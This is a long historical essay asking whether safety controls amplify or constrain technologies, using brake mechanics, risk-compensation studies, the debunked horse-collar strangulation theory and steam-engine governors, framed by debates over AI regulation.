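# Whether safety controls historically amplified or constrained the technologies they governed

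## The claim that brakes make cars faster, and how to test it

A safety control is a device, procedure or rule meant to keep a technology within acceptable limits. Examples include car brakes, boiler inspections and the training that teaches a chatbot to decline dangerous requests. Such controls cost money, and many stop people from doing things they would otherwise do. But according to a familiar saying, a car with good brakes can travel faster than a car without them. In debates about artificial intelligence, people use this saying to argue that work on making AI systems safe will also make them more capable. We can test whether history supports that argument by looking at horse collars, steam-engine governors, boiler rules, miners' lamps, train brakes, circuit breakers and nuclear reactor controls.

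The economist Joseph Schumpeter put the saying into print in 1942. He wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that his argument was no more paradoxical than saying that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". He was writing about patents, secret processes, long contracts, and prices that firms keep high to recover an investment quickly. Many economists thought these practices only withheld output from the public. Schumpeter compared investing in a fast-changing industry to shooting at a target that moves jerkily, and argued that firms need some protection before they will invest. An economist who inspects a firm at a single moment, he added, cannot see the long expansion that the restriction protects. But he accepted that a cartel system covering everything might "sabotage all progress", that the net effect depended on each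 industry's circumstances, and that we know little about what would have happened without the restrictions. His remark illustrates a thesis about business strategy, in which the brakes protect investors' money rather than people's safety, so it is not evidence about safety controls on boilers or trains.

People have since applied the saying to AI policy. In July 2023, when critics of regulation warned that rules for AI would make the United States lose its lead over China, Arati Prabhakar, then President Biden's chief adviser on science and technology, told a conference in Utah that regulation was like having brakes on a car. A well-designed rule "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control", she said, according to Fortune's *The White House's top A.I. official says regulation won't give China advantages*. She added that AI would reach its full power only once people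 trusted it. This is a separate argument from the one about brakes, because a driver in control of the car can choose to go faster whatever others think of it, while public trust increases a product's use even if the trust is undeserved. Other writers draw a similar lesson from the boiler codes of the steam age.

"The fastest cars need the best brakes," Suraj Srinivasan, a professor at Harvard Business School, said in February 2026 during Newsweek's *AI Governance* webinar. This is a weaker claim than Prabhakar's, because it is about what a fast car should have, and a car can be fast without good brakes. Srinivasan added that people are adopting AI faster than anyone can work out which brakes it needs. If he is right, the missing brakes have not stopped adoption so far, which is a problem for the view that speed depends on them. Prabhakar could reply that adoption would have been faster still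 with better brakes. That may be true, but it depends on comparing the actual world with one that nobody has observed, and every version of the saying needs such a comparison.

### What it means to amplify or constrain

*Usable capability* is what people can get a technology to do in practice, as opposed to what it could do if risk and unreliability did not matter. A racing engine in a car with no brakes has great power but little usable capability. A control *amplifies* a technology if it raises usable capability above the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the control, and *constrains* the technology if it lowers usable capability below that. In AI, the control at issue is *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend and avoid harmful behaviour.

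The main difficulty is working out what would have happened without the safety device. If a mill fits a new device and then produces more cloth, the increase may be due to the device or to better looms bought the same year. People without the device would also have adapted. Motorists without good brakes could have driven more slowly, built straighter roads or kept other traffic out of the way, and the right comparison is with the best of those alternatives. Brakes give a car a large advantage over the same car without them, but their advantage over the best alternative may be much smaller.

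A safety control can amplify a technology in three ways, and each needs its own evidence. It can make a hazardous setting usable, as brakes let a loaded lorry go down a mountain road. It can make output steadier, which matters when a machine feeds other machines and a surge or a stall would spoil the work. It can also make the technology more acceptable to buyers, insurers and town councils, who may approve it with a control when they would have refused it without one. A certificate can raise their trust even if the machine performs no differently.

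Controls also have different kinds of drawbacks. Somebody has to pay for the device and its upkeep. The control may reduce the machine's performance by adding weight or limiting its power. A rule may also forbid some uses, and the people who wanted those uses are often not the ones who benefit from the rule. A single control can therefore amplify a technology for its owner and constrain it for somebody else, so a verdict on the technology as a whole has to add up different people's gains and losses.

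### One brake, two ways to spend it

Simple mechanics show what a better brake makes possible. A car that travels at speed *v* first covers some ground while the driver reacts, and then more ground while the brakes slow it. With a reaction time *t* and a steady deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Suppose that a driver can see 100 metres of clear road and needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the brakes slow the car by 3 metres per second every second (3 m/s²), the formula becomes *v*² + 9*v* − 600 = 0, and the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is 20.4 m/s, or about 73 km/h. With brakes twice as strong, at 6 m/s², the limit rises to 26.8 m/s, or about 96 km/h. To that extent the saying is correct, because the better brakes raise the highest safe speed by nearly a third for the same driver on the same road.

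Doubling the braking deceleration lets a car travel at 96 km/h instead of 73 and still stop in the same distance. That increase of about a third is less than the 41 per cent that would be possible if only braking distance mattered. The car also covers 31 metres before the brakes bite at 73 km/h, and 40 metres at 96 km/h, which better brakes cannot shorten. The claim that brakes make cars faster looks strongest when the alternative is no brake at all. A car that could only roll to a stop, losing perhaps 0.3 m/s², would have to keep to about 26 km/h on the same road.

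But the driver with the new brakes need not speed up. At the old 73 km/h the car now stops in 65 metres, which leaves about 35 metres to spare. The difference matters as soon as something goes wrong. Suppose that the driver has misjudged the view and the obstacle stands at 80 metres, where the road seemed clear to 100:

| Car and driver | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Outcome with the obstacle at 80 m |
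|---|---|---|---|
| Old brakes (3 m/s²) | 73 km/h | 100 m | Hits it at 39 km/h |
| New brakes (6 m/s²), whole gain spent on speed | 96 km/h | 100 m | Hits it at 56 km/h |
| New brakes, old speed | 73 km/h | 65 m | Stops 15 m short |

A driver who uses the whole improvement to go faster ends up worse off in this mishap than the driver with the weak brakes, because the car hits the obstacle with twice the energy. A driver can use the metres of stopping distance that better brakes save for speed, for safety, or for some of each, but can't use the same metre for both.

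Brakes can also raise the capacity of a road. In 1938 Commercial Motor, a British trade magazine, calculated how much freight a stream of lorries could move past a point in an hour if each kept its full braking distance from the one ahead. Ignoring reaction time, the number of vehicles per hour is 7,200*a*/*v*, where *a* is the deceleration and *v* is the speed, in feet and seconds. The magazine multiplied this by the speed to get the hourly work, which cancels *v*, so the work depends only on the deceleration and the load. If reaction time is included, the hourly work rises with speed. In both cases, better brakes let more goods through while every lorry can still stop in time.

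None of this proves that brakes came first and speed followed. *Modern Braking*, a 1929 New Zealand newspaper article, describes the opposite order. It reports that traffic got faster every year and that brakes, which had lagged "a long way" behind speed for years, had to catch up. According to the article, only the recent arrival of four-wheel brakes had made general safety "at all assured". It gives stopping distances of 90 to 110 feet from 40 miles per hour for cars with such brakes a year or two earlier, which imply a deceleration of roughly 5 to 6 m/s². One newspaper article is weak evidence, but it describes motorists who accepted the danger of driving fast on poor brakes. A counterfactual in which everyone without good brakes drives prudently would leave these motorists out.

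### What drivers did with better brakes

*Offsetting behaviour*, also called risk compensation, means that users take more risk because a control protects them. This is bad for road safety, but it may support the saying that brakes make cars faster, since a driver who trades the whole safety margin for speed is going faster because of the control.

*A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving* (Gibson and Crooks, 1938) contains an early version of the idea. It describes the driver as comparing the field of clear road ahead with the zone the car needs in order to stop. In their account, speed can rise until the zone is nearly as large as the field, at which point driving begins to feel dangerous. A footnote adds that better brakes shrink the stopping zone, but the driver soon learns the new zone and "allows only the same relative margin between field and zone as before". More efficient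 brakes would therefore not, in themselves, make driving any safer.

That was theory. A decade later another writer, Smeed, accepted that such a tendency nearly always exists but saw no reason why it should cancel the whole benefit every time. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, quotes both passages and turns the dispute into a question of measurement:

actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × expected safety change

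The expected change is what engineers calculate if they assume nobody alters their behaviour, and *f* is the reaction of road users. If *f* is 0, people behave as before and the engineers are right. If *f* is −1, the change in behaviour cancels the whole gain, as Gibson and Crooks predicted. Smeed's view puts *f* between the two. Values below −1 mean the safety measure backfires, and values above 0 mean people become more careful.

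Anti-lock brakes gave researchers a good opportunity to estimate *f*. These brakes keep the wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer, and they usually shorten the stop, especially on wet roads. One German forecast that Evans cites predicted that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. In Munich, Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested them on working taxi drivers. According to the abstract of *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they assigned drivers at random to taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and gathered data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They were testing risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to return to a level of risk they accept, and so predicts that the brakes would have no lasting safety benefit.

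Data from German insurers showed more crashes among cars with anti-lock brakes than among similar cars without them, but riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy the system. The Munich trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning drivers to cars with or without it.

Taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, but the total did not change. Drivers seem to have taken less care on snow and ice than they should have, even with the new brakes. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. Measured by the number of crashes, *f* was therefore close to −1. But the crashes the brakes seem to have caused were milder than the ones they prevented, so Evans judges that total harm fell, though by less than engineers had expected.

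This evidence only partly supports the saying. It shows that drivers gave back much of a safety gain, but not that they got faster taxis in return. Drivers can also use the extra safety margin to be less attentive, which doesn't get passengers anywhere sooner. Evans expects drivers to turn better brakes into "speed, enjoyment, relaxation", and only speed is usable capability in the ordinary sense.

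American evidence gives less support to the idea that drivers with anti-lock brakes speed up. Crash statistics in the 1990s were similar to the Munich results. Cars with anti-lock brakes had 24 per cent fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28 per cent more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001), a study for the US road safety agency, reviews several attempts to explain the pattern. In one closed-course experiment with 80 drivers, those who heard an explanation of anti-lock brakes and practised emergency stops with them drove faster than drivers with ordinary brakes. Those who heard the explanation but did not practise showed no significant increase in speed.

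Mazzae and colleagues then looked for the effect on public roads, using laser speed guns and video cameras on bridges over four divided highways in Ohio. They recorded the speeds and number plates of nearly 10,000 vehicles and traced the plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes. Drivers with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, on both dry and wet roads. They concluded that drivers do not adapt to anti-lock brakes in everyday driving, but this goes further than the data, because speed on an open highway in daylight is weak evidence of how closely people follow the car ahead or how they take an icy bend.

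The same research programme found a simpler reason to expect little adaptation. In a national telephone survey, 18 per cent of drivers did not know whether their own car had anti-lock brakes. When researchers pushed a styrofoam car into the path of test drivers on a dry track, 69 per cent did not press the pedal hard enough to set off the system or lock the wheels. *Antilock braking system effectiveness in prevention of road traffic crashes in Iran* (2013) likewise finds no difference in overall crash rates and reports that owners knew little about how to use the system. A safety device may therefore fail to reduce crashes because its owners use it badly or hardly at all, rather than because it tempts them to drive faster.

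Where researchers could measure the trade-off directly, drivers used up most of the extra safety margin and kept some. In a 1976 experiment by Evans and a colleague, drivers waited at a crossing and judged the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could set the waiting car to accelerate briskly or sluggishly. Brisk acceleration gave drivers an extra half second of safety, and they used 0.37 seconds of it to accept tighter gaps, which makes *f* about −0.74. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them, but still had more grip in reserve.

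### Peltzman's claim and the replies to it

The best-known claim about offsetting behaviour concerns the safety features that the US government made compulsory in new cars in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists them as seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such devices. The economist Sam Peltzman looked at how deaths had actually changed over time. *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete" and that regulation had not reduced highway deaths. His data implied that regulation saved the lives of some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

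A study of this kind has to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, using incomes, ages, alcohol use and any other variables the economist chooses. Other researchers estimated this differently and got different answers. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used trends over time and found some offsetting, but the engineering effect of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

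Data on individual vehicles are a better test than national trends because they show which cars had the devices. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles from 1975 to 1978 and associated the federal standards with about 37,000 fewer deaths. The regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. This result is the most damaging to Peltzman, whose account requires those collisions to rise.

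Chirinko and Harper's *Buckle up or slow down* (1993) found an offset large enough to weaken the effect of regulation, though the estimate was imprecise. In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (2006), Winston, Maheshri and Mannering used data on individual drivers and found that cautious people were the most likely to acquire airbags and anti-lock brakes. After accounting for this, they detected no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, which suggested to them that drivers trade safety for faster trips. However, they inferred the faster trips from the missing safety gain, and drivers who never learned to use their anti-lock brakes would produce the same result.

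On the whole, the evidence suggests that drivers offset only part of the safety gain, by an amount that varies with the device and the driver. Evans points out that the American road death rate per mile was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, a fall that could hardly have happened if drivers always restored the old level of danger. Some of the variation comes from differences between drivers. In Israel, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) matched a year of national records on safety systems with speeding tickets. Cars with the systems got more speeding tickets, but only among those that also had parking tickets, which the study treats as a sign of a general readiness to break rules.

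The rest of the variation depends largely on what the driver can feel. Brakes, tyres and headlights change how a car handles on every trip, and Evans expects drivers to use part of any improvement in them to drive faster. A seat belt has no effect until a crash, and he puts *f* for compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2, which means they save almost all the lives expected. Most of the devices on Peltzman's list resemble the belt more than the brake. Few drivers know about the steel beams inside their doors, so the beams save lives without leading anyone to drive faster, and Evans takes *f* for them to be practically zero.

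## The horse collar and the theory that ancient harness choked horses

A horse collar is a padded ring that rests on a horse's shoulders and lets the animal pull a plough or a cart. The theory that Greek and Roman harness half strangled horses whenever they pulled hard came almost entirely from one French officer, who had reconstructed the harness incorrectly. For much of the twentieth century, many historians taught this theory and believed that the collar, in use in Europe by about the ninth century, let horses use their full strength for the first time. If they had been right, the collar would be an excellent example of amplification, because a device that spared the horse an injury would have multiplied the work people could get out of it.

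### How a harness carries the load

The theory started from a real difference between oxen and horses, which Gans (2004) explains in *The Medieval Horse Harness*. An ox has a well-protected neck, and pressure on the front of its body falls on the chest and shoulders, so a yoke or strap set high on the animal works well. A horse's neck sits further forward and is more exposed. Its windpipe is prominent and the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, lies close to the surface, so a tight neck strap can restrict breathing and blood flow. A good horse harness therefore has to put the load on the shoulders and chest and attach it low down, because a high attachment drags the strap up towards the throat.

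In the *throat-and-girth harness* that historians attributed to the ancients, a soft leather band goes round the neck and joins a yoke on top of the withers, the ridge between the shoulder blades. A girth under the belly holds the yoke down. The horse pushes against the neck band, which presses harder on the windpipe as the load increases.

A *breast strap* crosses the chest lower down, and a second strap over the back and belly stops it from riding up. The load pulls on the breast strap rather than on a point above the horse's back. Gans dates its arrival in Europe to about the sixth century. It is cheap, easy to mend and quick to take off, so gun crews were still using it to haul field cannon in recent centuries.

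The *padded collar* followed, perhaps in the eighth or ninth century. It is a padded tube with a rigid frame inside, and the driver slips it over the horse's head. The sides press on the shoulders, the bottom rests against the chest, and the load is attached near the lower end. According to Gans, the design has hardly changed in a thousand years.

### One officer's experiment becomes common knowledge

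Richard Lefebvre des Noëttes was a French cavalry officer who turned to the history of harness after an accident interrupted his career. In 1910 he harnessed horses the way he thought ancient sculptures and pictures showed, and concluded that a pair could pull no more than about 500 kg. In *Roman Traction Systems*, an online study of ancient harness, Weller finds no sign that Lefebvre des Noëttes asked an expert to help with the reconstruction.

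A Roman law seemed to confirm Lefebvre des Noëttes's result. The Theodosian Code, a fifth-century collection of imperial laws, capped loads on state post vehicles at limits ranging from 200 Roman pounds (66 kg) for the lightest cart to 1,500 (492 kg) for the heaviest wagon. He took the highest cap to be a physical maximum and wrote that in practice nobody could exceed it.

He published these results in 1924 and attracted little support. The expanded edition of 1931 did much better. Its new subtitle presented the book as a contribution to the history of slavery. The book argued that the Romans had used slaves for heavy work because their horses could not do it, and that the collar made slavery unnecessary. Jérôme Carcopino, the leading French historian of Rome, wrote an admiring preface that used the word "strangulation" several times. Lefebvre des Noëttes had used it once, and less dramatically.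 Gans thinks that Carcopino's vivid language did much to fix the idea in historians' minds.

The American historian Lynn White then brought the theory to English readers in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). He wrote that Lefebvre des Noëttes had "proved experimentally" that a team in yoke harness could pull only about 1,000 pounds. In the 1970s Jean Gimpel took the theory to a wider public in *The Medieval Machine*. He compared the Roman figure of 500 kg with the building accounts of Troyes, a French cathedral town. Pairs of horses there, he said, pulled wagons of stone weighing 5,000 kg in all, and sometimes 6,400 kg.

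Weller traced the Troyes figures, probably through an intermediate book on medieval roads, to an article on the building accounts. The article puts the average load from the main quarries at about 15 cubic feet of stone, or a little over a tonne. It mentions much larger loads from other quarries, but these date from after 1500, and it never gives the weight of a wagon. Gimpel's medieval and Roman figures are also not comparable, because his medieval total included the wagon and his Roman limit did not.

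Gans lists the standard histories of technology and observes that nearly all of them repeat the claim about Roman harness, always from the same source. The Cambridge Blog (2009) still blamed "archaic" harness for Rome's dependence on grain from North Africa and Sicily. Finding the claim in ten books therefore provides evidence from only one experiment, a risk in any argument that draws its examples from general histories.

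### What later tests showed

In 1977 J. Spruytte, an expert in modern harness driving, published new experiments using harness that the archaeologist M. A. Littauer had helped him reconstruct. They exposed the mistake made in 1910. Weller explains that Lefebvre des Noëttes had combined two real harnesses into one that never existed. Greeks and Romans around the Mediterranean used a *dorsal yoke*, which sat behind the withers and had a strap across the horse's chest. Some drivers in Roman Gaul used a *neck yoke*, which sat further forward and had a band round the neck. The 1910 harness put the yoke on top of the withers, so the strap rode up to the throat.

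When Spruytte placed the yoke behind the withers, the strap stayed on the chest. "The horses are not at all inconvenienced and raise neither head nor neck," he wrote, in a passage that Weller quotes, and they started, walked and trotted as they would in modern harness. Archaeologists digging at Wange in 1989 and 1990 found a metal yoke piece that fits the same position. Other ancient evidence also suggests that the strap did not choke horses. The Roman novelist Apuleius mentions sores that the strap had rubbed on horses' chests, and chariot teams galloped for four miles or more, which half-strangled animals could hardly have done.

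Spruytte's pair pulled 975 kg comfortably. Weller calls this double the limit set in 1910, but the comparison is misleading. *The Lefebvre des Noettes Review page*, by a web author writing as Seneca, reports that Spruytte's figure of about a tonne included the vehicle, while Lefebvre des Noëttes had counted only cargo. Elsewhere Weller gives Spruytte's load as 440 kg, which is probably the cargo alone. If so, his horses pulled slightly less cargo than the supposed maximum.

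Spruytte's horses worked on sand, whereas the 1910 photographs, as Seneca describes them, show a light two-wheeler with inflated tyres on a hard surface. Sand resists wheels much more than a street does, so Spruytte's horses probably had to pull harder, and they did so without distress. The 1977 trial is therefore good evidence that a correct Roman harness did not choke horses, but it does not establish how much cargo they could move.

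A Roman carving from Langres, which shows a wagon loaded with a large barrel, gives a better test of the 500 kg limit. Lefebvre des Noëttes had estimated that the full barrel weighed about 480 kg and treated this as the most that any ancient team could pull. Raepsaet (1982) re-examined the carving in *Attelages antiques dans le Nord de la Gaule*, a study of about thirty ancient images of harnessed animals from northern Gaul. He scaled the barrel against the driver, assuming a man 1.70 metres tall, and found that it would hold at least 700 litres. With the wood of the barrel and the driver himself, the load came to nearly a tonne, about twice the supposed limit. However, sculptors don't always work to scale, and the carving cannot prove that the barrel was full.

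He also calculated how hard the horses would have had to pull. He assumed a loaded wagon of 1,500 kg and a resistance of 1,600 newtons per tonne on hard ground, which gives 2,400 newtons. The slope of the draught pole raises this slightly, to 2,450 newtons, or 1,225 for each horse. Raepsaet compared the result with 4,250 newtons, the average force a horse can exert for a moment.

This makes the task look easier than it was, because a horse cannot keep up a momentary effort all day. Weller puts the pull of a working horse at 15 to 20 per cent of its weight, or roughly 740 to 980 newtons for a 500 kg animal. Raepsaet's figure of 1,225 newtons is above that range, but he chose high values for the resistance. So the Langres wagon is plausible on a good road, though perhaps without much strength to spare.

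| Case | Cargo | Cargo and vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Highest legal load, Theodosian Code | 492 kg | not stated |
| Lefebvre des Noëttes's limit for a pair, 1910 | about 500 kg | not counted |
| Spruytte's pair, 1977 | probably 440 kg | 975 kg |
| Langres wagon, as Raepsaet estimates it | nearly 1,000 kg, with barrel and driver | about 1,500 kg |
| Average stone load at Troyes, as Weller reports it | just over 1,000 kg | no record |
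| Heaviest Troyes load in Gimpel | 3,900 kg | 6,400 kg |

The reading of the Theodosian Code was wrong as well. Weller points out that the law required officials to inspect wagons and confiscate any excess load. A free workman who built an oversized vehicle faced exile, and a slave who did so faced the mines. Emperors would not have needed such penalties if horses had been unable to pull heavier loads. The rules also required eight to ten mules for a fast carriage carrying 1,000 Roman pounds. Even if the carriage weighed half a tonne, each mule would have pulled little more than 100 kg, far too little for the limit to reflect the animals' strength.

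Historians still disagree about the purpose of these limits. Weller thinks they protected the roads and kept the post fast. Gans doubts the road explanation because ox-drawn loads had no such cap, and argues that the limits spared the horses, which were expensive to replace. He still believes Roman harness worked badly under heavy loads. But even on his reading, the 492 kg limit restricted how hard the animals were worked, and a team could have pulled more.

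The link with slavery had been discredited earlier. Even if Roman horses had been useless for heavy work, oxen were available, and a yoke suits them. Raepsaet cites Burford's 1960 study, which used ancient building accounts to show that oxen hauled heavy loads. He also notes that slavery was not widespread in Gaul, where horse-drawn transport flourished.

### Why the error lasted

Amouretti (1991), in *L'attelage dans l'Antiquité. Le prestige d'une erreur scientifique*, asks why historians, especially in France, held on to a theory that was technically false. Refutations began in 1960 and became much stronger with Spruytte, yet few French historians took notice. She argues that the theory supported their existing belief that a "technical block" kept ancient civilisation from inventing things. Scholars debated what had caused the block without asking whether it had existed.

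Raepsaet thinks scholars' low opinion of ancient technology made them reject evidence they could see, and he gives an example from the same Langres carving. The carving shows blocks pressed against the wheel hubs and what look like rods under the wagon, which he thinks may be a brake. An earlier expert had also seen the blocks, but judged it very rash to conclude that Roman Gaul had so advanced a device.

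The corrections need some caution too. In 1979 Raepsaet accepted Spruytte's view that the neck band in Gaul sat low, at the point of the shoulder. By 1982 he had looked at more carvings and decided that it sat about halfway up the neck. He argued that it could squeeze the windpipe only when the horse pulled very hard, which the region's light carts did not require. This defence of Gallic harness is narrower than the defence of the dorsal yoke based on Spruytte's trial, because it holds only for modest loads.

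### Why horses were slow to replace oxen

Gans still thinks the collar mattered. He argues that it made the horse usable on farms in principle, but that farmers took centuries to act on this because they needed much else besides a collar.

Farmers first needed horses. The large Roman breeding programmes had disappeared with the western empire, and when nobles started new ones, they did so to breed warhorses. Farmers bought the animals that the nobles rejected. A working horse can live on grass alone only if it eats for nearly the whole day, so its owner also had to give up land to grow oats. An old horse was worth very little, while an old ox could be sold for meat and leather. Walter of Henley, who wrote on farming in the thirteenth century, estimated that a horse cost at least four times as much as an ox.

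Iron shoes also mattered, because unshod hooves softened and broke down in the wet soils of the north. Teams harnessed side by side wasted effort because the outer horses pulled at an angle. At 30 degrees, only about 87 per cent of a horse's pull moves the load forward. The *whippletree*, a wooden bar that came into use in the eleventh century, let every horse pull straight ahead and let farmers match a strong animal with a weak one.

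In return, a farmer mainly got speed. Gans estimates that horses could plough in two days what took an ox team three. They could also carry a rider or a pack, and a single horse could pull a harrow, the light toothed frame that breaks up clods after ploughing. The earliest picture he knows of a horse doing farm work shows it harrowing, in the late eleventh-century Bayeux Tapestry, about two centuries after the collar arrived.

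English records show that the change from oxen to horses was gradual. Langdon (1983), in *Horses, oxen and technological innovation*, which covers 1066 to 1500, found that horses made up nearly half of peasants' draught animals by the end of the thirteenth century. But on demesnes, the farms that lords kept in their own hands, oxen still outnumbered horses by two to one at the end of the fourteenth. Holmes and Thomas (2022), who study animal bones from 400 to 1400 in *…in winter, plough*, call cattle "the tractors of medieval England".

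Gans suggests that richer peasants bought horses first because poorer ones could not afford them. Langdon's findings don't fit this very well, since he places smallholders in the lead and says they valued an animal that could do many jobs. Price may explain part of the difference. Gans cites a price of about two shillings and sixpence for a peasant's workhorse between 1250 and 1350, when even a cheap riding horse might cost several pounds. He takes the low price as a sign that workhorses were small or weak, but it would also have let more households afford one.

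Trade mattered as much as harness to the use of horses. Langdon found that horse use grew as markets expanded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, above all for hauling. *The role of demesnes in the trade of agricultural horses* (Claridge, 2017) examined more than 300 manorial accounts from around 1300 and found that demesnes bred too few horses for their own needs and bought most of them, so even lords with good collars depended on other breeders.

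Langdon also concluded that these changes had little effect on farm output. Where horses made work cheaper, owners tended to spend the savings on consumption or other things outside farming.

### What people would have used without the collar

Recent archaeology has made the real alternatives to the horse collar look better than the strangling harness that the old theory compared it with. In *From Chariot to Carriage*, Crouwel, Brownrigg and Linduff (2024) describe the *yoke fork* as a form of shoulder traction because it passed the pull to the horse's shoulders. The fork was shaped like an upside-down Y, with legs that lay in front of the shoulders, and was standard on chariots from the Near East to China well before 1000 BCE. In China, drivers were using breast straps on fast single-horse carriages under the Western Han dynasty, which ended in 9 CE. Breast traction remained the traditional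 way to harness horses there.

The European collar also had local ancestors. Archaeologists have found evidence of many experimental harnesses from the region between the Seine and the Rhine, and Raepsaet sees the collar as a combination of two older devices, a breast harness below and a small rigid yoke above. Older types stayed in use alongside the collar. Raepsaet points to medieval pictures that show harness much like the Roman kind, and to Hungarian farmers who kept using the breast strap even for ploughing, although experts generally consider it worse for heavy work.

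Road haulage shows how little the collar achieved by itself. Langdon, quoted by Weller, saw little difference between the loads that horses hauled in Roman Gaul and in the Middle Ages. Weller also cites figures showing that the average load per horse rose from 300 kg in the 1700s to 550 kg by 1800. The collar barely changed over that period, so the increase must have come from something else, such as better roads, wagons or animals.

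### Whether a collar is a safety control

The horse collar is a safety control only in a loose sense. Its padding prevents chafing and its shape keeps pressure off the windpipe, but its main purpose is to carry the horse's force to the load, so it is closer to a car's drive shaft than to its brakes. It doesn't restrict what the driver can do. Farmers wanted it without being compelled by law, because a horse in pain pulls badly and its owner bears the loss.

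The load limits in the Theodosian Code are a much clearer case of a safety control. Officials enforced them against drivers who wanted to carry more, so they constrained the technology on any single trip. They may have helped the post as a whole if lighter wagons kept the roads in repair and the animals fit for work, but neither Weller nor Gans measures that benefit.

The evidence suggests that the collar improved haulage little, if at all, over a properly fitted dorsal yoke. The case for farming is stronger. Even Weller, who denies that medieval teams pulled heavier loads, accepts that the collar helped farmers put horses to the plough, which she says the Romans did not do. Gans's estimate that horses ploughed in two days what took oxen three suggests a rough ceiling of 50 per cent on the gain in ploughing speed. The collar deserves only part of the credit for that, since a breast strap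 would have secured some of the gain, and the farmer also had to pay for shoes, oats and the horse itself. That leaves a gain of well under 50 per cent, spread over several centuries, which is useful but far smaller than the nearly thirteenfold difference that Gimpel's figures implied.

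## Governors on steam engines and on cars

A centrifugal governor keeps a machine's speed nearly constant by cutting power when the machine runs too fast and restoring it when the machine runs too slowly. Unlike a horse collar, it holds the machine back, so it is a better test of the idea that restraint can make a technology more useful. The owner of a steam engine paid for the governor and benefited from the steadier speed. People later gave the same name to devices that stop a car or truck from going above a set speed. These limit the driver, but much of the benefit goes to other people.

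### From millstones to steam engines

Millwrights used spinning weights in windmills before anyone put them on engines. In a strong wind the millstones turned faster and tended to move apart, which spoiled the flour. A pair of weights on a turning spindle swung outwards as the speed rose, and a linkage used this movement to press the stones together. This corrected the grinding but did not regulate the mill's speed. In 1787 Thomas Mead patented a version that regulated the speed by linking the weights to a mechanism that furled the sails in a high wind and spread them again when the wind dropped.

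Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, described a centrifugal governor to Watt in a May 1788 letter. The millwright John Rennie had installed it at Albion Mills, a large steam-powered corn mill in London. Boulton and Watt's engines soon used the same device to control the throttle, the valve that admits steam.

The engine turns an upright spindle with two heavy balls hanging from it on hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise. The arms pull a sliding sleeve along the spindle, and the sleeve moves a lever that partly closes the throttle. Less steam reaches the cylinder and the engine slows. If the engine runs too slowly, the balls sink and the throttle opens.

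The height of the balls depends only on the speed. Let *h* be the vertical distance from the pivot down to the balls, *r* their distance from the spindle, *m* the mass of each ball, and *ω* the speed of rotation in radians per second. The arm has to support the ball's weight, *mg*, and also supply the inward force *mω*²*r* that keeps the ball moving in a circle. Since the arm pulls along its own length, the two forces are in the same ratio as *h* and *r*, which gives

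*h* = *g*/*ω*²

At 60 turns a minute the balls hang about 24.8 cm below the pivot, and at 66 turns about 20.5 cm. A 10 per cent rise in speed therefore lifts them 4.3 cm, which is enough to close a valve. Heavier balls hang at the same height, because mass cancels out of the formula, but they push harder on the lever.

### Speed errors and hunting

A governor of this kind reduces variation in speed but cannot hold exactly the same speed under every load. If the valve is fully open when the balls are at 24.8 cm and shut when they are at 20.5 cm, an engine that needs all its steam can run only at 60 turns a minute, because any higher speed would raise the balls and reduce the supply. The engine settles at about 63 turns with the valve half shut, and approaches 66 with almost no load.

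An engineer can reduce the error by changing the linkage so that a smaller movement of the balls shuts the valve. If 2.15 cm is enough, the range shrinks from 10 per cent to about 5. But the governor now reacts twice as strongly to any change, and it may overcorrect in one direction and then the other, which engineers call *hunting*. A heavy flywheel takes time to slow down, and the balls stay high until it does. By the time the speed is back to normal, the valve has closed too far, so the engine keeps slowing until the governor opens the valve too far.

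Charles Porter's *Engineering Reminiscences* (1908) describes the trouble that hunting caused him in New York in the 1850s. Porter, a lawyer who had taken up engineering, had built a steam-driven machine that dressed stone with six hammers, each striking 300 blows a minute. Although the load was constant, the speed rose and fell by about 12 per cent every six seconds. This left ridges on the stone about a fiftieth of an inch high and four inches apart, and he had to employ three or four stonecutters to chisel them off.

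Experts told Porter to buy a bigger engine and a much bigger flywheel. He decided instead that friction in the governor's joints was the cause. The joints stuck until the speed had changed enough to free them, and then the governor moved too far. He built a new governor with light balls, a long joint at the top and a heavy central weight, and ran it at 300 turns a minute instead of 50, which stopped the hunting. He credited the long joint for fifty years. He was over 80 when he concluded that the high speed had mattered more, because it gave the balls much more force to overcome the friction.

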